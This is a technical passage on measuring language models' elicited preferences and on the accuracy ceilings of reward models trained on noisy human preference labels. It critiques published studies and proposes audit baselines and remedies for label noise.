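*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large audit of this kind. The researchers presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with only A or B. In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's answers vary. They then swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders. If a model picks the kayak ten times out of ten in one order and four out of ten in the other, its recorded preference for the kayak is 14/20, or 70%.

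The researchers fitted a Thurstonian model to these rates. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

As in the risky joke example, a larger spread brings the predicted rate closer to 50%. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the software queried only some of them. It prioritised pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes it had rarely compared.

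Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence by measuring how confidently each model chose, how often its choices formed circular triads, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three results improved with a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads were circular. The researchers concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow. They also reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

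### Coherence from a trivial rule

A model could pass all three tests by always choosing the outcome whose text comes first in the alphabet. It would choose "A famous athlete sets a new world record" over "You receive $500,000" every time, in either order, and it would never produce a circular triad. A ranking over outcomes would predict its choices almost perfectly, even though the meaning of the outcomes had no effect on them.

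A less extreme rule is to sort the outcomes into a few classes, from terrible to wonderful, and guess within each class. The next table shows what four rules would score with ten answers in each order. Confidence here is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome.

| Rule | Average confidence | Circular triads | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin for every answer | 59% | 25% | 50% |
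| Always answer A | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Sort into nine equal classes and flip coins within each | 95% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Choose the first in the alphabet | 100% | 0% | about 100% |

With nine equal classes, one pair in nine falls within a class. The fitted utilities predict half of those choices and all the others, for an accuracy of 8/9 + 1/18 = 94.4%. A triad can be circular only if all three outcomes are in the same class, which happens 1/81 of the time, and a quarter of those are circular, for a rate of about 0.3%. Even with six classes, the rate is below 1%. So a low rate of circular triads does not show that a model makes fine distinctions between outcomes, especially when the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a free apartment.

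If a model chose between outcomes by alphabetical order, translating them would change many of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages and found that the fitted utilities correlated strongly across languages. The correlations were also strong when they changed the punctuation, the phrasing of the question or the labels on the options, or put a long software task before the question. These checks make a rule about spelling unlikely, but they don't exclude a rule such as "choose whichever outcome sounds more positive", which could produce similar choices in every language.

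The researchers compared these correlations with those for randomly generated utilities, which is an easy baseline to beat. If 90% of the variance in utilities came from the difference between good and bad outcomes, the utilities from two wordings would correlate at 0.9 even if their rankings within each class were unrelated. Calculating the correlation within each class would be a harder test.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear predictors to recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictors were more accurate for larger models. This is evidence that the ranking has some internal basis, but activity that encodes how positive a sentence sounds might give the same result.

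### The same letter in both orders

Critics of the study found pairs on which a model picked the same letter even after they swapped the outcomes, and argued that the question's format sometimes affected the answer more than any preference did. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that a model forced to choose can default to one letter when it is indifferent, much as a person might always tick the first box. Averaging over both orders records such choices as a 50–50 split.

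In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and money, with the options shown in both orders. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it picked whichever option was labeled A. On uncertain pairs in general, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B.

The example shows that GPT-4o responded to the amounts. But the results would look the same if GPT-4o had a weak preference at $3,000 and a stronger bias towards the letter A. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 in log-odds, and the bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever outcome is labelled A. The model picks x with probability σ(1 + 3) = 98% when x is A, and σ(1 − 3) = 12% when x is B. The average is 55%, but without the bias it would be 73%. Averaging removes the bias towards A, but it also makes a real preference look like near indifference.

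Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the right answer. This works best if the auditor can read the probability of each letter directly, because an estimate from ten sampled answers would be infinite if all ten were the same.

Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence is that averaging over the order of the options made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. But a habit of favoring one letter is noise to a utility model whatever its cause, so removing it should improve prediction under both explanations. The explanations predict different results when the auditor changes the question.

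| Change to the question | If a repeated letter expresses indifference | If the format drives the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Offer "no preference" | The model uses it mainly on pairs where it had repeated a letter | Its use depends mostly on its label and position |
| Reword the question | The same pairs remain balanced | Different pairs become balanced |
| Improve one outcome slightly | The improved outcome wins in both orders | The same letter still wins |

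For the car, the auditor could try every amount from $2,000 to $6,000. If GPT-4o kept answering A throughout that range but always preferred $6,000 to $2,000, it could not be exactly indifferent between the car and every amount.

### Evidence from other wordings and the chance to refuse

Mazeika and colleagues required a choice in every pairwise comparison, so they did not test what happens when a model can declare a tie. Their tests of different wordings favour the indifference explanation, but these tests covered only two models and compared whole lists of utilities, not the pairs on which a model gave the same letter after the options were swapped.

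One critic reran the comparisons of human lives with a more explicit prompt, in which each option said that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The study's lead author replied that the new prompt described different states of the world, so the utilities did not have to match. That may be right, but then the ratio of ten to one describes the answers to a particular prompt and should not be used to predict what GPT-4o would do elsewhere.

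An exchange rate can change a lot while the ranking of outcomes stays much the same. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln N + b. If a is 0.5 for two countries and their values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If a new wording halves the difference in b, the rate falls to about 3.2, but the model still ranks the countries in the same order.

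An informal experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared forced answers with answers that allowed refusal. Each model was shown pairs of tasks from a set of 12, which ranged from writing a poem to designing a lethal virus, and was asked to choose one from each pair. In one condition, the model replied in its own words and could refuse both tasks. In the other, the software accepted only a choice of one of the two. One of the 12 tasks was to do nothing, and its rating was used as the zero point.

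Each task stayed on the same side of zero in both conditions, but the sizes of the ratings differed a lot. Both models often refused to choose between two tasks they rated poorly, so free replies gave little information about which was worse. Free replies also let the models reason before answering, so the differences may not come from the chance to refuse. Including "do nothing" was useful because it set a zero point. Without one, the winner of a forced choice between helping to make a virus and helping to sabotage a power plant could look like something the model wants to do.

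### Why low temperature makes answers look reliable

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, and the software adjusts these probabilities using a temperature setting before picking an answer. With two possible answers, it divides the log-odds by the temperature. If A leads B by 0.2 in log-odds, the model picks A 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.1 and practically always at 0. The reversal rate falls from 49.5% to 21% and then to zero, although the model's underlying lean towards A is no stronger.

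Suppose a language model labelled the invented dataset and was almost evenly split on 36% of the pairs, which were scattered across the ranking, and certain about the rest. At a temperature of 1, it reverses its answer on 18% of repeats and produces about 295 circular triads. At 0, each close pair receives one arbitrary answer that never changes, so the reversal rate falls to zero, but about 295 circular triads remain. An analyst who estimated error from the reversal rate would expect error to produce no circular triads and conclude that every one came from a cyclic preference.

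Repeating the same prompt more often would not help, because answers to the same wording are correlated. Suppose an auditor uses eight wordings and collects 20 answers to each. If answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for clustered data is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 160 answers carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. At a temperature of zero, the correlation is close to 1, and they carry about as much information as eight.

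### Improving an outcome step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences respond sensibly when an outcome improves. If a model prefers a decent generator to a kayak, for example, it should be at least as likely to prefer an excellent generator to the kayak. They took outcomes from the utility-engineering study and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. After checking the resulting sets of seven, they kept 100. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order at a temperature of 0.

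The researchers' main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of ladders on which the win rate against a given outcome never falls from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better version 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models' values are.

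A score of 59.5% may be better than it sounds, because one small dip counts as a failure for the whole ladder. If each of a ladder's six upward steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, a model would pass 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of ladders. The study did not calculate how often a model with one stable ranking and a realistic error rate would pass.

A model can also get a perfect score for strict monotonicity while ignoring the improvements. If it always answered A, its win rate would be 50% at every step, which counts as monotonic because it never falls. Ajayi and colleagues also tested each ladder for a rising trend, and the two measures disagreed in several cases.

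| Model | Strict monotonicity | Ladders with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Invented model that always answers A | 100% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, but the researchers note that its average curves were unusually flat, so some of that score may reflect a weak response to the improvements. The same possibility complicates their finding that reasoning makes the GPT-5.4 models more coherent, since reasoning lowered the share of significant trends at all three model sizes.

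At a temperature of zero, even a 51% lean toward one option produces a win rate near 1 if the order of the options does not matter. Win rates near 0 or 1 therefore do not by themselves support the researchers' remark that the models committed firmly to their choices. The trend test also counts 140 answers per ladder and comparison outcome, but most are copies of the same 14.

Another of their tests has a better baseline. They predicted held-out choices from the step on the ladder and the identity of the comparison outcome, then repeated the analysis with the steps shuffled. Their score, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect prediction, averaged 91.8% with the real steps and 66.4% with shuffled ones. The shuffled score exceeds 50% because some comparison outcomes are easier to beat than others, so comparing 91.8% with 50% would overstate how much the ladder contributes to the prediction.

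### Asking for values in dollars

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' money valuations are consistent with each other. They gave six models descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted, so the answers were judgments on that person's behalf, not the models' own preferences. In separate questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for one flight, flat or hotel room, and for the price change that would make one offer as attractive as another.

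Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for a room that costs $250, and up to $420 for a room that costs $330. The first room is worth $50 more than its price to that person, and the second is worth $90 more. When the model compares the rooms directly, it should estimate that the second could cost $40 more and still be as good a deal as the first. If it instead estimates that the second would have to be $10 cheaper to match the first, the two methods recommend different rooms.

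Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and found the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. They allowed each item any value, so a poor fit could not come from a wrong formula for, say, legroom. All six models failed the test overall, and five failed it for every one of the nine user descriptions. The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and flats, and between 19% and 45% for hotels.

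When the researchers compared direct answers with the difference between two separate valuations, 42% to 88% of the comparisons disagreed by more than sampling error could explain. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5% of comparisons. The models' answers were therefore much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was, which is a reason to trust a ranking of outcomes more than an exchange rate calculated from it. Ford and colleagues point out that people also value things differently when a question changes, and without human answers to the same questions it is unclear whether models do worse.

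### Using preferred outcomes as incentives

A person who strongly prefers one outcome will usually work harder for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They fitted utilities for seven models over religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case.

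The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the incentives.

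| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first version | Model–task combinations with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The effort instruction makes the first result informative. Without it, a score near 50% could mean the models always write as well as they can, or the judges cannot tell good entries from bad ones. The average of 51.2% has an interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any general effect is small. The count of 0 out of 28 is weaker evidence, because each combination had at most 300 pairs and would have needed a win rate of about 59% to pass the corrected test.

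In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes involved saving lives, so a model might have had reason to try hard for either. But the models' entries were also no better when winning would lead to a preferred outcome than when the prompt offered no outcome. The models produced worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they had not simply ignored the sponsor. Safety training may explain that result, even if models have no general tendency to work for outcomes they prefer.

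Mazeika and colleagues reported some evidence that utilities guide less restricted answers. They asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows agreement between two ways of asking about preferences, but the choices were hypothetical. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects on their performance. Elicited preferences may therefore predict what a model recommends better than how well it performs.

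### An audit procedure for models

1. Add control items to the list of outcomes. Two identical outcomes measure the pull of each letter, and an obvious pair such as $10 or $10,000 checks that the model is reading. Include about 50 meaningless outcomes, such as "Event dax occurs". If the model ranks those as coherently as the real ones, the ranking may come from features of the text.
2. Ask about each pair in both orders and draw new letters for every question, since letters that stay with a pair can create stable cycles. Report the two orders separately before combining them, and average the log-odds if the letter probabilities are available.
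3. Use several wordings and at least two languages. One wording should ask which outcome is worse. A model with a real preference should switch its choice, while a model that picks the longer text will choose the same outcome again.
4. Collect repeated samples at a temperature of 1, in separate conversations. Treat each wording as a cluster when calculating intervals. If the budget is limited, more wordings are usually worth more than further repeats.
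5. Offer "no preference" in a random half of the questions and vary its position. After each tie, ask which outcome the model leans towards. Compare the tie rate on pairs where the model had repeated a letter with the rate on the rest.
6. Test whether the preferences affect a task, and include an instruction or incentive that is known to change performance on it.

Each statistic needs a baseline that a model without meaningful preferences could reach, and preferably a harder one too.

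| Statistic | Easy baseline | Harder baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence over 20 answers | 59%, from coin flips | Confidence on the meaningless outcomes |
| Circular triads | 25%, from coin flips | One ranking with the error rate seen across wordings |
| Held-out accuracy | 50%, from coin flips | 94%, from nine crude classes |
| Correlation between wordings | Zero, from random utilities | Correlation within each class of outcome |
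| Strict monotonicity over seven steps | 3%, from random answers that repeat exactly | 100%, from always answering A |
| Error in dollar values | Sampling error around one set of values | People's answers to the same questions |
| Wins for the preferred incentive | 50%, from no effect | The gain from an instruction to try hard |

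## How accurate a reward model can be on noisy labels, and what to do about the noise

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some preference labels during training and measuring how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Raters' slips and guesses limit this accuracy because no model can predict them. An accuracy of 80% might therefore be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy the labels are.

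### The accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest agreement that a perfect predictor could reach with a set of noisy labels. A perfect predictor always picks the response that the rater would choose more often over many repeats. In the invented dataset, the 18% reversal rate gives two different ceilings:

- If every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the perfect predictor matches the other 90%.
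- If raters guess on 36% of pairs and never slip on the rest, it matches the whole 64% and half of the guesses, or 82% in total.

For a given reversal rate, a perfect predictor misses the fewest labels when every pair is equally noisy, and the most when some pairs are coin flips and the rest are certain. Any other explanation of that rate therefore gives a ceiling between the ceilings for these two cases. For example, Bradley–Terry raters with equal gaps of 1.52 have a ceiling of 89%. Sampling error in the 300 repeats widens the range to 78–92%.

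These figures are for a predictor that is given the rater's identity. Most reward models don't have this input and give a response the same score for every rater. For these models, stable disagreement between raters also lowers the maximum accuracy, so the calculation should start from the 26% disagreement rate.

| What the model predicts | Ceiling if every pair is equally noisy | Ceiling if some pairs are coin flips and the rest certain |
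|---|---|---|
| A known rater's labels (18% reversals) | 90% | 82% |
| Any rater's labels (26% disagreement) | 85% | 74% |

### From an observed score to true accuracy

Suppose a reward model matches 80% of the held-out labels, and each label has a 10% error rate. If the model is right on a share a of pairs, it matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.80 = 0.90a + 0.10(1 − a)

a = (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 87.5%

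If raters instead guess on 36% of pairs, the model matches half of those labels by chance, which is 18% of all pairs. Its accuracy on the pairs where the rater has a preference is (0.80 − 0.18)/0.64, or 97%. A model that scores 80% may therefore have a lot of room to improve or almost none.

The 87.5% figure assumes that the model and the raters make mistakes independently. The model's true accuracy would be only 70% if it also made a mistake on every mislabelled pair, perhaps because it shared the raters' bias toward long answers, and 90% if it were right on all of those pairs.

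Dividing by 0.80 also magnifies sampling error. With 500 test labels, the interval around the observed 80% is about 3.5 percentage points either side, and the correction widens it to 4.4. A developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can skip the correction, because independent errors shrink the difference between the models by a fifth but don't change which one is ahead.

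### Comparing one designer with the rest

Another way to estimate a ceiling on accuracy is to have several people label the same pairs. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of five professional designers to compare posters, logos and other graphics from four image generators. All five members of a group judged every pair. They averaged the majority's share of the votes across pairs and got a ceiling of 0.741, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four.

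That description is wrong for a 3–2 split. The larger share is 0.6, but it includes each designer's own vote when determining the majority. If we leave out one of the three designers in the majority, the other four split 2–2, which counts as half a match. If we leave out one of the two in the minority, the others favour the opposite design 3–1, which is a miss. The strict result is therefore 3/5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

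| Split | Share of pairs | Larger vote share | Strict leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average over all pairs | | 0.741 | 0.60 |
| Five designers who flip coins | | 0.688 | 0.50 |

Coin flips would score 0.688 on the study's formula, so 0.741 is less impressive than it looks. (The study lists 0.625 for coin flips, but that is the chance of a 3–2 split rather than the average vote share.) However, a model that gives one answer per pair can't match more than 74.1% of the individual votes, because it must miss at least two votes in every 3–2 split.

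Zhu and colleagues' best model matched the majority of the five designers on 61.1% of held-out pairs, and they conclude that it is about 13 points short of a single designer. The strict comparison suggests that it is about level with one. A symmetrical beta distribution of opinion closely reproduces the three vote splits and implies that a sixth designer would match the majority of the five on about 61% of pairs. A perfect predictor would match it on about 76%, so the model can still improve, but only by predicting the panel better than another designer would.

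Some of the room for improvement is on the pairs where all five designers agreed, and the model was right on only 65.3% of them. Even a perfect predictor would miss a few of these, because five designers choosing at random would all agree on 6% of pairs.

### Splitting a panel in half

With a larger panel, researchers can split the listeners at random into two halves and compare their majority verdicts. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, using recordings from four commercial text-to-speech systems. Fifteen listeners had chosen the better recording in each pair. The halves agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with 81% in BVCC, an older collection whose recordings have audible faults.

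An accuracy ceiling can be calculated from disagreements between half-panels in the same way as from reversals. If two halves of a panel disagree on 47% of pairs, a perfect predictor would match one half's verdicts between 53% and 62% of the time. For BVCC, the range is 81% to 89%. The whole panel's majority verdict is more stable than a half-panel's, so its ceiling is somewhat higher.

Asonitis and colleagues also report "human ceilings" of 76.4% for the commercial recordings and 88.7% for BVCC. Each ceiling is the share of listeners who agreed with the majority, counted only on pairs with a clear majority. Selecting those pairs inflates the figure. If fifteen listeners flipped coins and an analyst kept only the pairs with at least 11 matching votes, the average listener would match the majority 76% of the time. The best automatic predictor matched listeners on 52.8% of the commercial pairs,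 and most of the gap between that and 76.4% may be impossible for any predictor to close.

### When a model beats its raters

A reward model can match a rater's labels more often than another rater does, even when the test is sound, although agreement between raters is often treated as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. Two raters with independent 10% error rates agree on 82% of pairs, because either of them can be wrong. A perfect predictor matches 90% of either rater's labels, because only the rater can be wrong. If the labels are instead the majority vote of five such raters, a sixth rater would match 89% of them and the perfect predictor 99%.

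Something similar may have happened with BVCC, where a predictor called SCOREQ matched listeners' average ratings on 90.9% of pairs, above the 88.7% human ceiling. Averaging removes much of the listeners' individual error, so the average is easier to match than a single listener's ratings. The two figures also cover different sets of pairs, so a score above the ceiling doesn't suggest that anything went wrong.

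A score above the perfect predictor's ceiling is more suspicious. If 10% of labels were wrong, a reward model would be very unlikely to match 95% of 500 held-out labels by chance. The developer should first check for leakage, meaning that information about the test labels reached the model during training. In the invented dataset, each prompt's six pairs share a rater. If the developer put four of these pairs in the training data and two in the test data, the model could learn that rater's taste and exceed the ceiling for a model with no information about the rater. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same split prevents this.

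The ceiling may also be wrong, especially with few raters. Inoshita (2026), *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studies emotion labels for texts rather than choices between responses. In one dataset with an average of 3.4 raters per text, the estimated share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier beat a perfect predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a warning of possible leakage or a misplaced ceiling. The study estimates the ceiling from half of the raters and scores the classifier against the other half, to avoid fitting the ceiling to the same noise it is meant to measure.

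### Leaving the labels alone

A developer who has measured the noise may not need to do anything about it. If random flips affect every pair equally, the better response still gets more than half of the labels, so a reward model with enough data will rank the responses correctly. But each label carries less information. For close pairs, a flip rate of ε multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision.

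| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

An early experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, fits this pattern. They used a reward model in place of human raters, added noise to its labels and trained a small language model on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the untrained version by less than ten points. The often-quoted drop of thirty points comes from much noisier labels, since losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong.

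Those language models had 770 million parameters and are now well out of date. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that also used a reward model as the rater, with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons, with one label each. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. A perfect predictor would therefore match only 66.4% of the noisy labels, even though the rater's scores contain no mistakes.

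The researchers used the smaller reward models to pick the best of many responses and measured the gain in the large model's scores. With or without noise, the gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For reward models of the same sizes, this curve explained about 95–96% of the variation with noisy labels and 99% with clean labels. Noise could still reduce the gain, since a lower curve can have the same shape. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the pattern may take more comparisons to become clear when the data is noisy. Bradley–Terry noise is also relatively mild, because it mostly changes labels on pairs with similar scores, where choosing the worse response lowers the score only slightly.

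Leaving the labels unchanged does the least harm when the apparent noise is real disagreement. If 70% of raters prefer a warm response and 30% a blunt one, the fitted difference in reward between them is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which preserves the 70/30 split. A language model trained to maximise that reward may still be warm every time.

### Dropping or reversing doubtful pairs

A filter removes the labels that seem least likely to be right. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose scores were too close to predict a winner confidently. This did not help with random flips, because they were as common among the remaining pairs as before. It did help when mistakes were concentrated on close pairs, even with a threshold that discarded over half the data. A much stricter threshold left too little data and made the results worse. Their filter used scores from the model that defined the correct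 answers, so a developer without such a model should expect a smaller benefit.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a filter that developers could build. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked the labels by how strongly the models' average scores supported them. In one pair near the bottom of the ranking, the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

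Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate slices of the ranked data. Models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than chance on validation data, and those trained on the next 20% performed at about chance. The team calls the lowest group's labels incorrect and reports that reversing them improved training.

The result does not show that the labels were mistakes. The researchers had selected them because they contradicted the ten models, so a new model trained only on these labels would learn roughly the opposite of what the ten had learned, whether the raters had made mistakes or had a minority taste. The researchers also checked the ranking against GPT-4, which agreed with only 16% of the labels in the lowest group of the validation data. That supports the ranking if GPT-4's judgments are the right standard, but they may reflect the majority's preferences.

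In the example of warm and blunt responses, such a filter could remove or reverse all the labels from the 30% who prefer blunt answers. The labels would then be unanimous, and the fitted gap would grow from 0.85 without limit. Before deleting a group of labels, a developer should have the original raters relabel a random sample from the group.

### Using soft labels

A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability. If four out of five raters choose A, the label can be 0.8, and training pushes the reward gap toward ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Soft labels preserve disagreement among raters, but they require several raters per pair and may not improve accuracy. In a set of trial runs, Zhu and colleagues varied whether the labels were hard or soft, along with several other settings, and found no clear difference.

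Uniform label smoothing needs only one rater, because it gives every label the same probability, such as 0.8. This discourages a model from becoming too confident about any one label. But smoothing a label to 0.8 has the same effect on training, on average, as flipping it 20% of the time, so it adds to the shrinkage that real flips have already caused.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compared several remedies after randomly flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two datasets. GPT-5.1 judged each method's responses against those from ordinary DPO, on a scale where 1 is even and 2 means winning every time. Uniform label smoothing scored between 0.76 and 0.91, worse than ordinary DPO in all six tests.

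Smoothing can also hide disagreement by treating unanimous and divided pairs the same way. Wang and colleagues instead set each pair's soft label from their ten models' scores. In the study-advice example, the chosen response gets a label of about 0.003, which practically reverses the rater's choice. This method poses the same risk to minority preferences as deleting or reversing labels.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

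If a developer knows the flip rate, they can change the loss so that the flips cancel on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If the true label is A, the recorded label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases gives the ordinary loss for A. The next table shows the gaps a model would learn for two pairs, given unlimited data.

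| Treatment | Pair where 95% truly prefer A | Pair where 75% truly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| 20% flipped, ordinary loss | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| 20% flipped, 20% smoothing | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 20% flipped, corrected for 20% | 2.94 | 1.10 |
| Clean labels, wrongly corrected for 20% | no limit | 2.40 |

In the tests by Qu and colleagues, a corrected loss scored between 1.22 and 1.41, better than ordinary DPO every time. Their method, which learns a weight for each label, scored between 1.24 and 1.61. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, it gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the weights barely differed, at 0.52 and 0.50. All these tests used artificial flips spread evenly over the data, which suits a correction that assumes a single flip rate. Noise from guesses, position habits and differences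 in taste isn't spread evenly.

The corrected loss keeps falling as the score gap in favour of a recorded label grows, so it can lead a large model to memorise individual labels. Fitting the flip model directly avoids this. The probability it predicts for a recorded label can't go below ε, so a label that strongly contradicts the scores has almost no further influence on them.

The last row of the table shows how the correction goes wrong when the "flips" are real preferences. The correction treats a 5% minority as mistakes and pushes the gap towards infinity, and it shrinks a 25% minority to about 8%. Using the invented dataset's 26% disagreement rate as the flip rate would erase a 25% minority. The correction should use an estimate of slips alone, which is at most about 10% in this dataset.

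### More raters or more pairs

The remaining option is to buy new labels. For training, one label on each of three new pairs is usually better than three labels on one pair. If we measure information by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, a single label with a 10% error rate provides 0.64. A majority vote of three such labels is wrong 2.8% of the time and provides 0.89, while three single labels on different pairs provide 1.92 in total, more than twice as much.

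This assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond its label. If an expert has to write the prompt or check long documents first, more raters per pair may be the better choice. With a 10% error rate, the two designs break even when preparing a pair costs about four times as much as labelling it. Ideally, the comparison would rest on an experiment that spent the same budget on each design, but neither Aouad and colleagues nor Inoshita ran one.

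Adding raters per item helps more with measuring a ceiling than with training. In Inoshita's study, the range of possible ceilings was about 0.10 wide for the dataset with 3.4 raters per text and 0.05 for one with 8.5, although the datasets also differed in other ways. A developer can label most training pairs once and give a random few hundred pairs to several raters, with each rater labeling some of them again.

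| Situation | Better use of the next labels |
|---|---|
| Errors are mostly slips, and new pairs are cheap | More pairs, one label each |
| Preparing a pair costs more than about four labels | Three raters per pair |
| The ceiling for a test set is unknown | Several raters and some repeats on a random sample |
| Raters seem to have lasting differences in taste | Several raters per pair, with every vote kept |
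| Most pairs are near ties | New pairs with clearer differences, or a tie option |
| Raters share a bias, such as a liking for long answers | Neither, until the instructions or the choice of raters change |
| The model already scores near the ceiling | A test set with more votes per pair, before any more training data |
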